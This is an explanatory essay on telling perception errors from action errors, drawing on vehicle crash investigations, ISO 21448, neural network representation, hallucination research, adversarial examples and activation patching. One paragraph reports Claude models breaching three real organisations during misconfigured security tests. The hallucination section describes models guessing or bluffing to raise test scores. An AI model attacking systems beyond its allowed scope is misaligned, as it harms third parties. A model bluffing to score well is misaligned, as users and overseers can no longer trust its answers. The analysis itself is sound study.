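Car engineers also distinguish a broken part from a sound part that yields a bad result, and they have a separate safety standard for each. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which BSI, the British standards body, describes as safety in the event of system failures. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that can arise when nothing has failed. It defines the safety of the intended functionality as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards due to functional insufficiencies. These insufficiencies include gaps in the specifications of what the vehicle should do and of its electronic parts, and poor performance by those parts.

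The software company itemis counts hardware failures and software bugs as malfunctions because in both cases the system departs from its specification. A camera that meets its specification but can't pick out a white lorry against a bright sky has a functional insufficiency instead.

An insufficiency causes harm only when features of the driving scenario, called triggering conditions, expose it. ASAM's *Automotive Industry Insights* treats finding these conditions as the main work of meeting ISO 21448. The bright sky is a triggering condition for the camera. We could also call the frog's inability to tell pellets from flies an insufficiency, and a swinging pellet its triggering condition.

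Engineers use "malfunction" slightly differently from the philosophers Millikan and Garson. Suppose a carmaker forgets to specify that its cars should detect people who cross between junctions. A car that doesn't detect these people meets its specification, so to an engineer it isn't malfunctioning. But its makers presumably wanted it to avoid hitting anyone, and it can't avoid these people because of how it is built. On the philosophers' definition, the car is malfunctioning if its makers built it for conditions that include such crossings.

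ISO lists several ways to reduce these risks, including changing the system, restricting its use and handing control to someone else, but the last two do not correct the insufficiency.

### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the car's logs from Uber. The details below come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

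The car detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from the usual goal of objects in that class, such as following the lane, and from its tracking history, the places where the car had already detected it. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the tracking history.

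| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Drove on at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still | Drove on |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | Drove on |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left | Drove on |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, by turns | Standing still and along the lane to the left, by turns | Drove on |
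| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | Drove on |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left | Drove on |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |

Uber's automated car repeatedly misrepresented the movement of a woman walking across the road. Its software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. It discarded her tracking history because Uber had designed it to. It also never classified her as a pedestrian, which the NTSB attributes to a design that did not consider people crossing away from a crosswalk. In ISO 21448's terms, the unstable classification looks like poor performance by a component, and the omission of such pedestrians like a gap in the specification.

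The braking software also contributed to the crash. By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car correctly represented an obstacle in its lane. But Uber had programmed a one-second pause before emergency braking because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. Uber thus accepted a greater risk of a late response in exchange for fewer false alarms, which is the trade-off that signal detection theory describes. After the pause, the software would brake as hard as Uber allowed only if this would avoid the collision altogether. Otherwise it would alert the operator and slow down gradually, even if braking hard would make the impact less severe.

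Based on the logged speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the pause began. Tempe police determined that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, and at that rate a car travelling at 43 mph stops in about 21 metres. Immediate full braking might therefore have stopped the car just short of her. With a short delay in the brakes, the car would still have hit her, but at a speed well below the actual impact speed of about 39 mph.

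The Tempe car made errors in both perceiving and acting. If it had correctly predicted the pedestrian's path a few seconds earlier, it would have had time to stop gently, and if it had responded better once it correctly detected the danger, it would at least have reduced the impact.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone, and did not include either of these errors in that statement. She looked down six seconds before the impact and back up about one second before it, and the NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to react. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and ineffective oversight of operators among the contributing factors. Uber had relied on the operator to make up for the software's known limitations, but the software did not alert her when the pause began.

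Uber had also set Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, and its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so the real results might have been worse.

### A collision of the wrong kind

A single false classification seems to explain what a driverless Cruise car did after a collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw them into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car braked hard and moved to the right but still hit the pedestrian. It stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging the pedestrian forward.

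According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the software decided whether to pull over or stay in place after a collision partly by where the impact was. It misclassified this impact as one from the side, so the car pulled over. Pulling over suited the collision the car represented, much as the woman on the staircase steps correctly for the ten steps she sees. Cruise also gives a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path as a triggering condition.

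One could still fault the rule for choosing the manoeuvre. If the rule had kept the car where it was after hitting a pedestrian, whichever side the system classified as struck, the false classification would have done no harm. Cruise names the "Collision Detection Subsystem" as the faulty component, but this does not settle whether the classification or the rule was at fault, because the subsystem both classified the collision and chose the response. In Millikan's terms, it contained both a producer and a consumer.

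### The pole in Phoenix

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley. In Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), the company gives four conditions that had to hold together for such a collision:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the surface the car could drive on.
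- The perception system gave the pole a low damage score.
- The pole was in the car's intended path, for example because the car was pulling over.
- There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

A damage score is presumably an estimate of how much harm hitting an object would do. If so, the car may have detected the pole correctly and misrepresented only the harm of hitting it. Such a score seems to be partly a description of the object and partly an instruction about how hard to avoid it, like what Millikan calls pushmi-pullyu representations. Waymo attributes the score to perception, but another company's planning software could calculate the same number, and an identical error would then count as a planning error.

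The crash required all four conditions, so either a correct map or a suitable score would have prevented it. Waymo changed both the map and the software. *The Waymo Utility Pole Crash* (2024), a blog post on the recall, asks how a low score for utility poles got through peer review, simulation and road testing. It suggests that the car could probably have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble. If so, tests of ordinary driving might never have revealed the problem with the score, because one of the conditions for the crash would have been missing.

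### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the Tempe, San Francisco and Phoenix cases, the investigators and companies reported no broken component. The two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, however, began with false readings from an angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A control function called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when that angle seemed too steep. Aviation Safety Network reports that a falsely high reading from one sensor could make MCAS do this repeatedly.

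Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Investigators found that the left sensor, a replacement installed the day before, had an undetected 21-degree bias (Keneally, 2019, *Indonesian aviation authority releases report on the Lion Air crash*). The following March, a false reading from the left sensor of an Ethiopian Airlines aircraft set off MCAS four times (SKYbrary, *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*). The crew could not overcome it.

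On both flights, MCAS acted as Boeing had specified, but in response to a false signal. In the Lion Air case, the part that produced the signal was defective, as with the woman whose double vision makes her fall.

MCAS relied on only one sensor. The Lion Air investigators listed Boeing's incorrect assumptions about how crews would respond as a contributing factor, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives. Partly because of these assumptions, the single sensor seemed acceptable and met every certification requirement. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* adds that Boeing followed US guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer. In the terms of the car standards, a malfunction in the sensor exposed an insufficiency in the design of MCAS. Comparing the sensor's readings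 with those of a second sensor could have revealed that something was wrong, even if it couldn't show which one was wrong.

### Cases from 2025 and 2026

In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because some cars had stopped for a school bus and then driven on while the bus's lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. The cars had a feature that kept them from holding up priority vehicles such as buses. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), this feature caused the problem only after an August software release changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. Some cars then wrongly classified themselves as obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

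We can't infer where an error occurred from where a company repaired it. Waymo's car reached its false conclusion because its prediction changed, but the fix Waymo describes changes the car's priorities, so that it no longer puts getting out of a vehicle's way above staying stopped for a school bus. The updated car could keep misjudging what the bus was about to do and still behave correctly.

On 12 January 2026, after this recall, another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin, Texas. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. The car stopped and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The error was the assistant's, and the car acted on the answer as one would expect.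 Koopman writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall did not fully fix the problem. The January incident alone is weak evidence for this, because the wrong answer could have caused even a car with perfect software to pass the bus. But Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reported a further case on 25 March.

Waymo left open which part of the system was at fault when it recalled 3,871 vehicles over freeway construction zones. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the error to the cars giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failing to recognise the zone, or both. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. A car that failed to recognise the zone misrepresented the road, while one that recognised it and drove in to avoid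 another hazard made a bad choice. The new software improves recognition, changes the priorities, and makes the car slow down if it detects that it may be in such a zone.

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) concerns two nighttime crashes in 2024, in which Ford cars using the BlueCruise system hit stationary cars at over 70 mph. Three people died. Neither Ford had a mechanical defect before the crash, and the NTSB concluded that the circumstances were probably beyond what the Fords' collision-avoidance systems could handle.

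BlueCruise requires the driver to watch the road, so Ford fitted a camera to monitor the driver's gaze. A brief glance ahead was enough to reset the timer for the distraction alert, and the monitor couldn't distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. If the monitor's signal meant only that the driver's eyes pointed forward, it was true even when the driver was looking at a phone, and Ford was wrong to rely on it. If it meant that the driver was attending to the road, it was false. Dretske's bacterium raises the same problem, but here Ford's purposes can help to settle it. Ford wanted to detect distraction, which supports calling the signal false.

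Tesla's driver-assistance system FSD relies on cameras alone and has a way to detect when poor visibility degrades their images. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) reports that, in the crashes the US road-safety regulator reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view or did not warn the driver until just before the crash. In some of these crashes, FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Bickhard requires that a system be able to detect its own errors, and these crashes show that the part that detects errors can itself be wrong. NHTSA was still requesting data from Tesla in July 2026 (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026).

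A collision can also occur without any obvious error by the car. Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision* describes a student in Santa Monica who got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly between two stopped vehicles. A Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her, and the NTSB records minor injuries. If the car could not have detected her sooner, the case resembles the step that gives way under a healthy walker. But one could argue that 17 mph was too fast beside a queue of cars near a school, which would make the choice of speed an insufficiency.

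The same questions apply to AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers. In July 2026, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. The misconfiguration was an error in the tests, regardless of how the models represented their targets. A model also misrepresented its surroundings if it mistook a real organisation's systems for part of the exercise. If it recognised them as real and continued, its error was in its conduct.

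### Leveson's objection

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson argues that safety is a property of a whole system, and that accidents often arise from interactions between parts that each meet their requirements. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. It probably crashed because its legs produced a brief signal as they unfolded, well above the surface, and the software interpreted this signal as a landing and shut off the engines. Such signals were normal for the legs, and the software responded to them as its engineers had intended, so neither part failed.

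Waymo's school-bus recall may be another example. The feature for priority vehicles had caused no such trouble before the August release, and the new prediction method may have been better in most situations. In Tempe, too, discarding the tracking history would have mattered less if the classification had been stable, and a one-second pause would have mattered less if the car had predicted the woman's path earlier. If every part behaves as described, model-based diagnosis will find no faulty component.

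This is a strong objection to looking for a single culprit, but we can still ask what the system represented. In Leveson's own theory, every controller, human or automatic, has a "process model" of the thing it controls, and accidents can happen when this model doesn't match the thing's actual state. The lander's software falsely represented the craft as being on the ground. Leveson argues that correcting such an error may mean changing the requirements that connect the parts, not replacing one of the parts.

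The Lion Air investigators also avoided attributing the accident to a single cause. They defined a contributing factor as anything whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe, and listed the factors chronologically rather than by importance. This approach is useful for preventing accidents, but it puts a miscalibrated sensor and a wrong assumption about pilots in the same category, so the list alone doesn't show which part malfunctioned.

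### Hindsight, missing data and interested parties

Investigators know how each case ended, which makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that people who have learned the outcome of an event judge it to have been more predictable than other people do.

Hindsight also affects which facts in a log seem important. It makes the repeated reclassification in Tempe look like an obvious sign of trouble. Uber's cars had travelled that route about 50,000 times, and the log of one fatal trip can't show how often the software reclassified people on trips that ended safely. If it did so every day, the reclassification was still a defect, but it doesn't by itself explain why only this trip ended in a death.

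For many crashes, investigators don't have a log as complete as the one from Tempe. Ford's remote data collection did not transmit direct signs of a crash, such as airbag deployment, and one set of data from the San Antonio crash ended about five and a half minutes before the impact. The NTSB concluded that NHTSA's data on such crashes are probably incomplete. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, which NHTSA thinks may have led to under-reporting. We therefore can't use the known cases to estimate how often errors come from perception and how often from action.

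Much of the evidence also comes from companies with an interest in the result. Manufacturers write their own recall reports, and Cruise and Waymo gave no entry under "Description of the Cause" in the reports above. Tesla supplied the estimate that its updated software might have affected three of the nine crashes that NHTSA had identified. In Tempe, the NTSB found Uber's figures for the car's movements consistent with data from Volvo's own recorders, but it had no independent record of how Uber's software had classified the woman.

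Cruise states that its updated software would have kept the car stationary in San Francisco. Comparing what happened with what would have happened if only one part had been different can locate an error, and controlled tests of trained networks try to do the same. But Cruise is judging its own repair, and an outside investigator would need the software and the original sensor data to check the claim.

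## What a trained network is supposed to represent

Engineers wrote the rule that made the Cruise car pull over, so an investigator can find out what the rule was for. Nobody writes such rules for the inside of a neural network. A network consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit combines the numbers it receives, weighting some more than others, and passes on the result. The units' results for a particular input, such as a photograph, are the network's activations. They change with the input, while the weights stay the same.

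The weights come from training. Engineers give the network an example, measure how far its output is from the one they want (the "loss"), and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the loss. They repeat this for a huge number of examples. Nobody decides what a particular unit will respond to, so when it responds to something odd, there is no design to check it against.

### Four candidates for a network's function

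An error counts as a failure only relative to a function, and a network's function could be any of at least four things. The running example in *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021), an imaginary network called SmartCredit, helps to separate them. Its programmers trained it on millions of old credit cases, adjusting its weights to bring its scores closer to those human assessors had given. A bank now uses it to decide on mortgages. Lucie applies, SmartCredit gives her a very poor score of 550, and the bank turns her down.

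Whether 550 is a mistake depends on what the score has to match.

| Candidate function | What Lucie's score has to match |
|---|---|
| The training objective | The score the old assessors would have given her |
| What training retained | The pattern in applicants' data that the network came to rely on because it reduced the loss |
| The designers' intention | How likely she is to repay a loan |
| The user's purpose | Whatever the user wants to know, such as whether lending to her would be profitable |

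Suppose the assessors used to mark down people from Lucie's part of town, although those people repaid their loans as reliably as anyone else. Lucie's score of 550 may then be right by the training objective but wrong by the designers' intention. Or suppose that people in the old cases who followed fans of French film on Twitter mostly had low scores by coincidence, and the network came to rely on this. If an assessor would have ignored Lucie's taste in films, her score is wrong by the training objective, but it is still the score that the retained pattern gives. A landlord who used SmartCredit to choose tenants would add another standard without changing the network, much as the franchise did when it moved the drinks machine to Panama.

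The selected-effects account of function points to the first two candidates. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue that training is a form of selection, and that the function of a set of weights depends on its role in reducing the loss. Unlike mutations, adjustments in training aren't random, but Goldstein and Levinstein don't think this matters, because either process provides a goal and a difference between normal and abnormal pursuit of it. That seems right, since learning in animals isn't random either. The two candidates still compete, much as "food" competes with "small, dark, moving" as the content of the frog's signal.

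The designers' intention is a good standard for a network's output, just as it is for a trackpad. It is less useful for activations in the middle layers, because the designers usually had no intentions about those.

Language models raise a further problem, because in their first and longest stage of training they are trained only to predict text. A model takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to each word that might come next (strictly, each token, which may be only part of a word). Critics conclude that its internal states can only be about patterns of words. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world may be a means of predicting text. For example, some grasp of physics would help in predicting the next word of a physics textbook. Training could therefore favour states that represent physical facts, but one has to examine a given network's activations to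 find out whether it has done so.

### A cow at night

Suppose a network that restores noisy photographs has a pattern of activation that occurs almost every time the photograph shows a horse. Someone then gives the network a noisy photograph of a cow at night. The same pattern occurs, and the restored photograph shows a horse.

This is Fodor's disjunction problem again. The pattern was false if it means "horse", but true if it means "horse or cow at night", in which case the error came later, in the layers that turned it into a picture of a horse. A record of which photographs produce the pattern is consistent with both meanings. A researcher who looked for a pattern that occurs only for horses might even reject the network's real "horse" pattern because it is sometimes wrong.

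Under a teleosemantic theory, a researcher looks at training as well as the finished network to determine what a pattern represents. Suppose the pattern lasted because it helped to restore pictures of horses, while responding to dark cows only made the loss a little worse. Then horses, not dark cows, explain why the network has the pattern, so the pattern means "horse" and its response to a dark cow is a misrepresentation.

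The training history may not give such a clear answer. Perhaps the training photographs included no cows at night, so nothing in training counted for or against this response. Engineers call such a difference between training inputs and inputs in use a distribution shift. Its role here is much the same as that of the absence of normal conditions for an animal. Millikan could say that the pattern is false, because the later layers succeeded in the past when there was a horse. But someone could describe those successes more broadly, as Winning did with the mice and the hawks.

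It's also possible that no single pattern has the job of representing horses. The loss depends only on the final picture, so a network might do well with patterns that each respond to several unrelated things, such as horses, submarines and spiders' legs, if later layers can combine patterns to tell these apart.

One can object that we don't need the history, because an error is just a false prediction. On this view, we should look at what the pattern leads the network to expect. If it leads the network to confidently fill in a horse's head, and the original photograph shows a cow's, the network was wrong. If the network instead gives equal chances to a plain brown coat and a black-and-white one, the pattern may really mean "horse or cow at night", in which case there was no error. This test works even on a finished network whose training data are lost, and it covers things that played no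 part in training.

I think the objection is right that predictions are good evidence of what a pattern means, but wrong that they make functions unnecessary. Predictions determine what the pattern means only after something else has determined what the output is for. The restored horse is a false prediction only because the network's function is to recover the original scene. If its function were to turn gloomy photographs into pictures of horses, the same output would be a success.

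### When a near fit counts as an error

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed in 2023 that an internal state represents a property, in the context of a task, only if it meets three conditions. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, restate them:

1. The state carries information about the property.
2. The system uses that information to perform the task.
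3. The state could misrepresent the property.

The third condition is the hardest to apply. Geiger and colleagues discuss a task in which a network receives two shapes and two faces and has to decide whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. A simple algorithm compares the shapes, compares the faces, and then compares the two results. Suppose a network works this way, except that one pair of different faces puts it into the state that matching faces normally produce, so it gives the wrong answer. It's natural to say that the network misrepresented those faces as matching.

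However, a second algorithm, identical to the first except that it treats this one pair of faces as a match, fits the network perfectly. If the network is running the second algorithm, its internal state is correct by that algorithm's standard. Geiger and colleagues conclude that misrepresentation by such intermediate states seems to depend on our sometimes preferring the less accurate description of the network.

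They suggest two reasons for preferring the simpler algorithm. It may better predict what the network will do with new inputs. And if a larger system treats the wrong answer as an error and tends to correct it, the simpler algorithm describes what the network is moving towards.

A perfect fit also means little if we may match the network's states to the algorithm's steps in any way we like. Geiger and colleagues discuss a proof by Sutter and colleagues (2025) that, given this freedom and some fairly weak assumptions, every network that performs a task implements every algorithm for it. Geiger and colleagues accept that this is implementation in a minimal sense, but it doesn't explain much, because a good explanation should extend to new cases. If a child uses the simple algorithm for shapes and faces, and can tell an upward arrow from a downward one, she should also succeed when arrows replace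 the faces.

This approach best supports calling an error a misrepresentation when errors are rare and irregular. If the restoring network's "horse" pattern also occurs for every cow at night, "horse or cow at night" is nearly as simple as "horse" and predicts the pattern better. Reliable misrepresentation causes a similar difficulty for teleological theories, although here the difficulty comes from the demand for good predictions rather than from evolutionary history.

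Researchers may also misunderstand each other because they use "representation" in different ways. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three uses across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science. In the loosest, a state represents anything it carries information about, so misrepresentation is impossible. A brain area that responds to faces and to electrical outlets that look like faces represents "faces or outlets". The second use also requires the information to be useful for some task and in a format the system could use. If the task is to recognise other people, the response to an outlet is an error. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that this second use gives no way to decide which task to assume.

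In the third, the system must use the state, so a misrepresentation is a state that helps to cause a mistaken action. Baker and colleagues add "misuse", in which a state carries good information but the rest of the system uses it wrongly. Their example is someone who reaches to the wrong side of an object while wearing prism goggles.

The loosest use of "representation" causes trouble when people draw large conclusions from it. Some researchers have found that networks with different designs and training data organise their inputs in similar ways, and have proposed that the networks are converging on the structure of reality. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object that such similarities can't solve the disjunction problem, which is to explain why a state represents horses rather than horses or dark cows. The usual measure checks whether two networks treat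 the same pairs of inputs as alike. Two networks that both grouped dark cows with horses would match on those inputs whether or not the grouping was a mistake.

### Why language models state falsehoods

In May 2025, Adam Kalai and his colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that we should expect such falsehoods, known as hallucinations, from the way developers train and score these models.

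The first part of their argument concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to match the probabilities of a large body of text. They compare producing a correct answer with the easier task of judging whether a given answer is correct. The judging test consists half of valid answers, as common as they are in the training text, and half of wrong answers picked at random. Any language model can serve as the judge. If each question has V valid answers and E wrong ones, the judge accepts an answer when the model gives it a probability above 1/E. Kalai and colleagues prove that:

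error rate ≥ 2 × (rate of misjudgement) − V/E − δ

Here δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the answers it accepts and their total probability in the training text.

Suppose people ask a model equally often about the birthdays of 100 people, and the training text always answers with the correct date. The model has learned 80 of the dates perfectly. It has learned nothing about the other 20, so for each of those it gives all 365 possible dates a probability of 1/365.

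1. Each question has one valid answer and 364 wrong ones, so the judge accepts answers with a probability above 1/364.
2. It accepts the 80 dates the model has learned and rejects everything else, including the 20 true dates it hasn't learned.
3. True dates make up half the test, and it misjudges a fifth of them, so its rate of misjudgement is 10%.
4. The accepted answers have a total probability of 80% both in the model and in the training text, so δ is zero.
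5. The error rate must therefore be at least 2 × 10% − 1/364, or about 19.7%.

The model's actual error rate is 20% × 364/365, or about 19.9%, so the bound is close.

The model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know" to the 20 questions. Since the training text always gives a date, this would raise δ to 20%, and the bound would no longer require any errors. Pretraining discourages this, because a model with a large δ could reduce its loss just by rescaling its probabilities. In this sense, some falsehoods result from doing the pretraining task well. Kalai and colleagues also show how to estimate the number of these falsehoods from the training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, a model right after pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

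Developers then adjust the model further in a stage called post-training, partly to reduce such errors. Kalai and colleagues think falsehoods survive this stage because of how people score models. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Suppose two models each know the answers to 80 out of 100 questions. The first declines to answer the remaining 20, while the second guesses, with a one-in-four chance of being right each time. The first scores 80, and the second on average scores 85 but states 15 falsehoods.

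They propose that tests announce a penalty for wrong answers. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses nine, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 90%. The model that guesses would then gain 85 points for its right answers and lose 135 for its 15 wrong ones, scoring −50.

On this account, a model that invents a birthday need not be malfunctioning. It predicted text well, and guessing was the best way to score highly on the tests. It failed only to do what its designers intended, if they wanted a truthful assistant, and to give the right date to a user who wanted it. Car engineers would probably call this a functional insufficiency, because the scoring rule leaves out something that the people who wrote it cared about.

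The system can also output a falsehood without a false internal representation. In the example, the model spreads its probabilities for an unknown birthday evenly over the year, which fairly reflects what it has learned. The falsehood appears only when the system picks one date and outputs it as the answer. This may be less true after post-training, which can make a model's probabilities less well calibrated.

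Other falsehoods have different causes. DeepSeek-V3 also answered "2" or "3" when Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". They attribute this mostly to a limitation of the model, which receives words in chunks of several letters. Their evidence is that a related model answers correctly by spelling the word out step by step. When a model repeats a common misconception from its training text, it may be reproducing that text accurately.

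### Criticisms of the guessing account

The argument about scoring shows that guessing would raise scores, but not that any particular model guesses for that reason. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both inability and incentive as causes without separating them empirically. It proposes to separate them by comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. A model may be about equally unable to answer either kind, but the honest replies would differ. The paper presents this as a complement to the theory, not a correction. The distinction matters on a selected-effects view, because a habit of guessing has the function of raising scores only if raising scores is part of why the habit persisted.

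Others think better scoring would leave much of the problem in place. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that fundamental limits and flawed data guarantee some false output, and that scoring amplifies it. It adds that developers often train models on human preferences, and that people tend to prefer confident answers to hedged ones. A model could therefore learn to bluff even if every public test penalised bluffing.

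*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) discusses both the guessing account and a stronger claim by Xu and colleagues, who proved in 2024 that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a simple system could avoid hallucinating by looking up answers in a database, doing sums with a calculator, and otherwise outputting "I don't know". Much of this disagreement seems to be about what counts as an error. Xu and colleagues define hallucination as any departure from the correct answer, which seems to include "I don't know", whereas Kalai and colleagues treat that reply as valid.

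### Bugs that look like bad answers

Some wrong answers come from malfunctions. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had become worse. In a postmortem that September, Anthropic traced the problem to three overlapping bugs in the systems that ran the models. One bug sent some requests to servers configured for much longer texts. Another sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that didn't belong, so that Thai or Chinese characters appeared in replies to English questions. The third, in the compiler for the chips, could make the system drop the most probable next token.

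The third bug is the clearest case of a fault in a consumer. Even when the network computed the right probabilities, the step that used them to choose a token could go wrong. The servers that received the misdirected requests may have worked as configured, and the fault lay in the routing. None of this required a change to the network's weights.

A user could not have told from a single wrong answer whether the cause was a bug or ordinary guessing. Anthropic's own tests did not clearly reveal the bug, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A better test is to run the same weights on the same question with software that works correctly. Stray Thai characters should then disappear, but the model would still tend to invent birthdays it hadn't learned.

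### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input slightly altered to change a network's output. A few pieces of tape on a stop sign, or an invisible change to the pixels in a photo of it, may make an image classifier miss the sign. Because the alteration seems trivial to people, the network's response looks like a plain malfunction.

Cappelen and Dever argue that even "misclassification" may be the wrong word. The network learned to separate two sets of training photographs by detecting some complicated property of the images, which they call S. In training, S and stop signs nearly always went together, but the taped sign is a stop sign without S. If the network is a stop-sign detector, it has made a mistake, but if it is an S detector, it has correctly classified the sign as lacking S. They add that two networks trained on the same photographs can classify new ones differently,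 which suggests that the networks detect different properties.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues gave evidence that such properties can be real regularities. They altered photographs slightly so that a network misclassified them, then relabelled each one with the class the network had given it. A picture that still looked like a dog to people might now be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures classified unaltered photographs much better than chance, although nearly all its training labels looked wrong to people. The alterations that led to the label "cat", for example, must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats.

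On this view, the first network was sensitive to a pattern that does help identify cats, though people don't notice it and an attacker can easily imitate it. The network made no error relative to what training retained, but it failed to do what its designers intended. They wanted it to respond to the animal's visible shape and would have rejected this pattern if they had known about it.

Later work limited the claim. In a published discussion of the paper that same year, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fooled a network but were useless for training a new one to classify ordinary photographs. Some adversarial examples therefore seem to exploit quirks of a particular network rather than regularities in the world. In 2023, Ang Li and colleagues reported that the patterns Ilyas and colleagues identified were much less useful to networks trained in other ways, such as by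 filling in missing parts of images. The patterns may therefore be shortcuts for one kind of training task rather than general features of cats.

Cappelen and Dever consider whether we could avoid the question of content by treating the classifier's output only as evidence that a stop sign is present, like a reading from an instrument. They are sceptical, because the output is good evidence about a new photograph only if S and stop signs still occur together. Success on the training photographs doesn't guarantee this, and someone who uses the classifier on a road has to know when one occurs without the other.

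## Experiments that locate errors inside trained networks

Researchers can record every activation in a trained network, change any of them and run the network again on the same input. This gives them far more access than biologists have to a toad, and lets them test explanations they couldn't distinguish by observing the network's behaviour alone. They can read a state with a probe, change the state, or replace or retrain one component, and each method supports a different conclusion.

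### Reading a state with a probe

A probe is a simple model that researchers train to read one fact from a network's activations. For example, they might use a probe to test whether a network that takes in diagrams carries information about which way an arrow points.

1. They collect diagrams for which they know the arrow's direction.
2. They run each diagram through the network and record the activations at one layer.
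3. They train the probe to predict the direction from these activations. Most probes just multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results.
4. They test the probe on new diagrams.

If the probe does well, the layer carries information about direction in a form that a simple mechanism could use. A probe that does badly is weaker evidence, because the layer may still carry the information in a form the probe can't read. Baker and colleagues give the example of the retina, whose output carries information about what object a person is looking at, even though a simple probe could not extract it.

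A probe can also succeed by using a shortcut. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) trained probes to read facts such as the colour of node A from small patches of a diagram. On some patches the probes scored almost perfectly by reading whatever colour was there, without identifying node A. The team solved this problem by adding diagrams with no node A and training the probes to give a separate answer for them.

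Even without a shortcut, a probe doesn't show that the network uses the information, so it can't show that a state meets Harding's second condition for being a representation.

### Changing a state

To test for use, researchers change a state and see what happens to the output. The usual method is activation patching, which Geiger and colleagues call an interchange intervention:

1. Run the network on one diagram, say with an arrow from A to B, and record a chosen state.
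2. Start a run on a second diagram, which is the same except that the arrow goes from B to A.
3. Overwrite the chosen state with the recorded one and let the later layers continue.
4. Check whether the answer changes to "A to B".

If the answer changes, the state carries information about direction that affects the answer. The recorded state also occurred on a real input, whereas overwriting the state with random numbers might change the answer only by putting the later layers into a condition they never meet in use.

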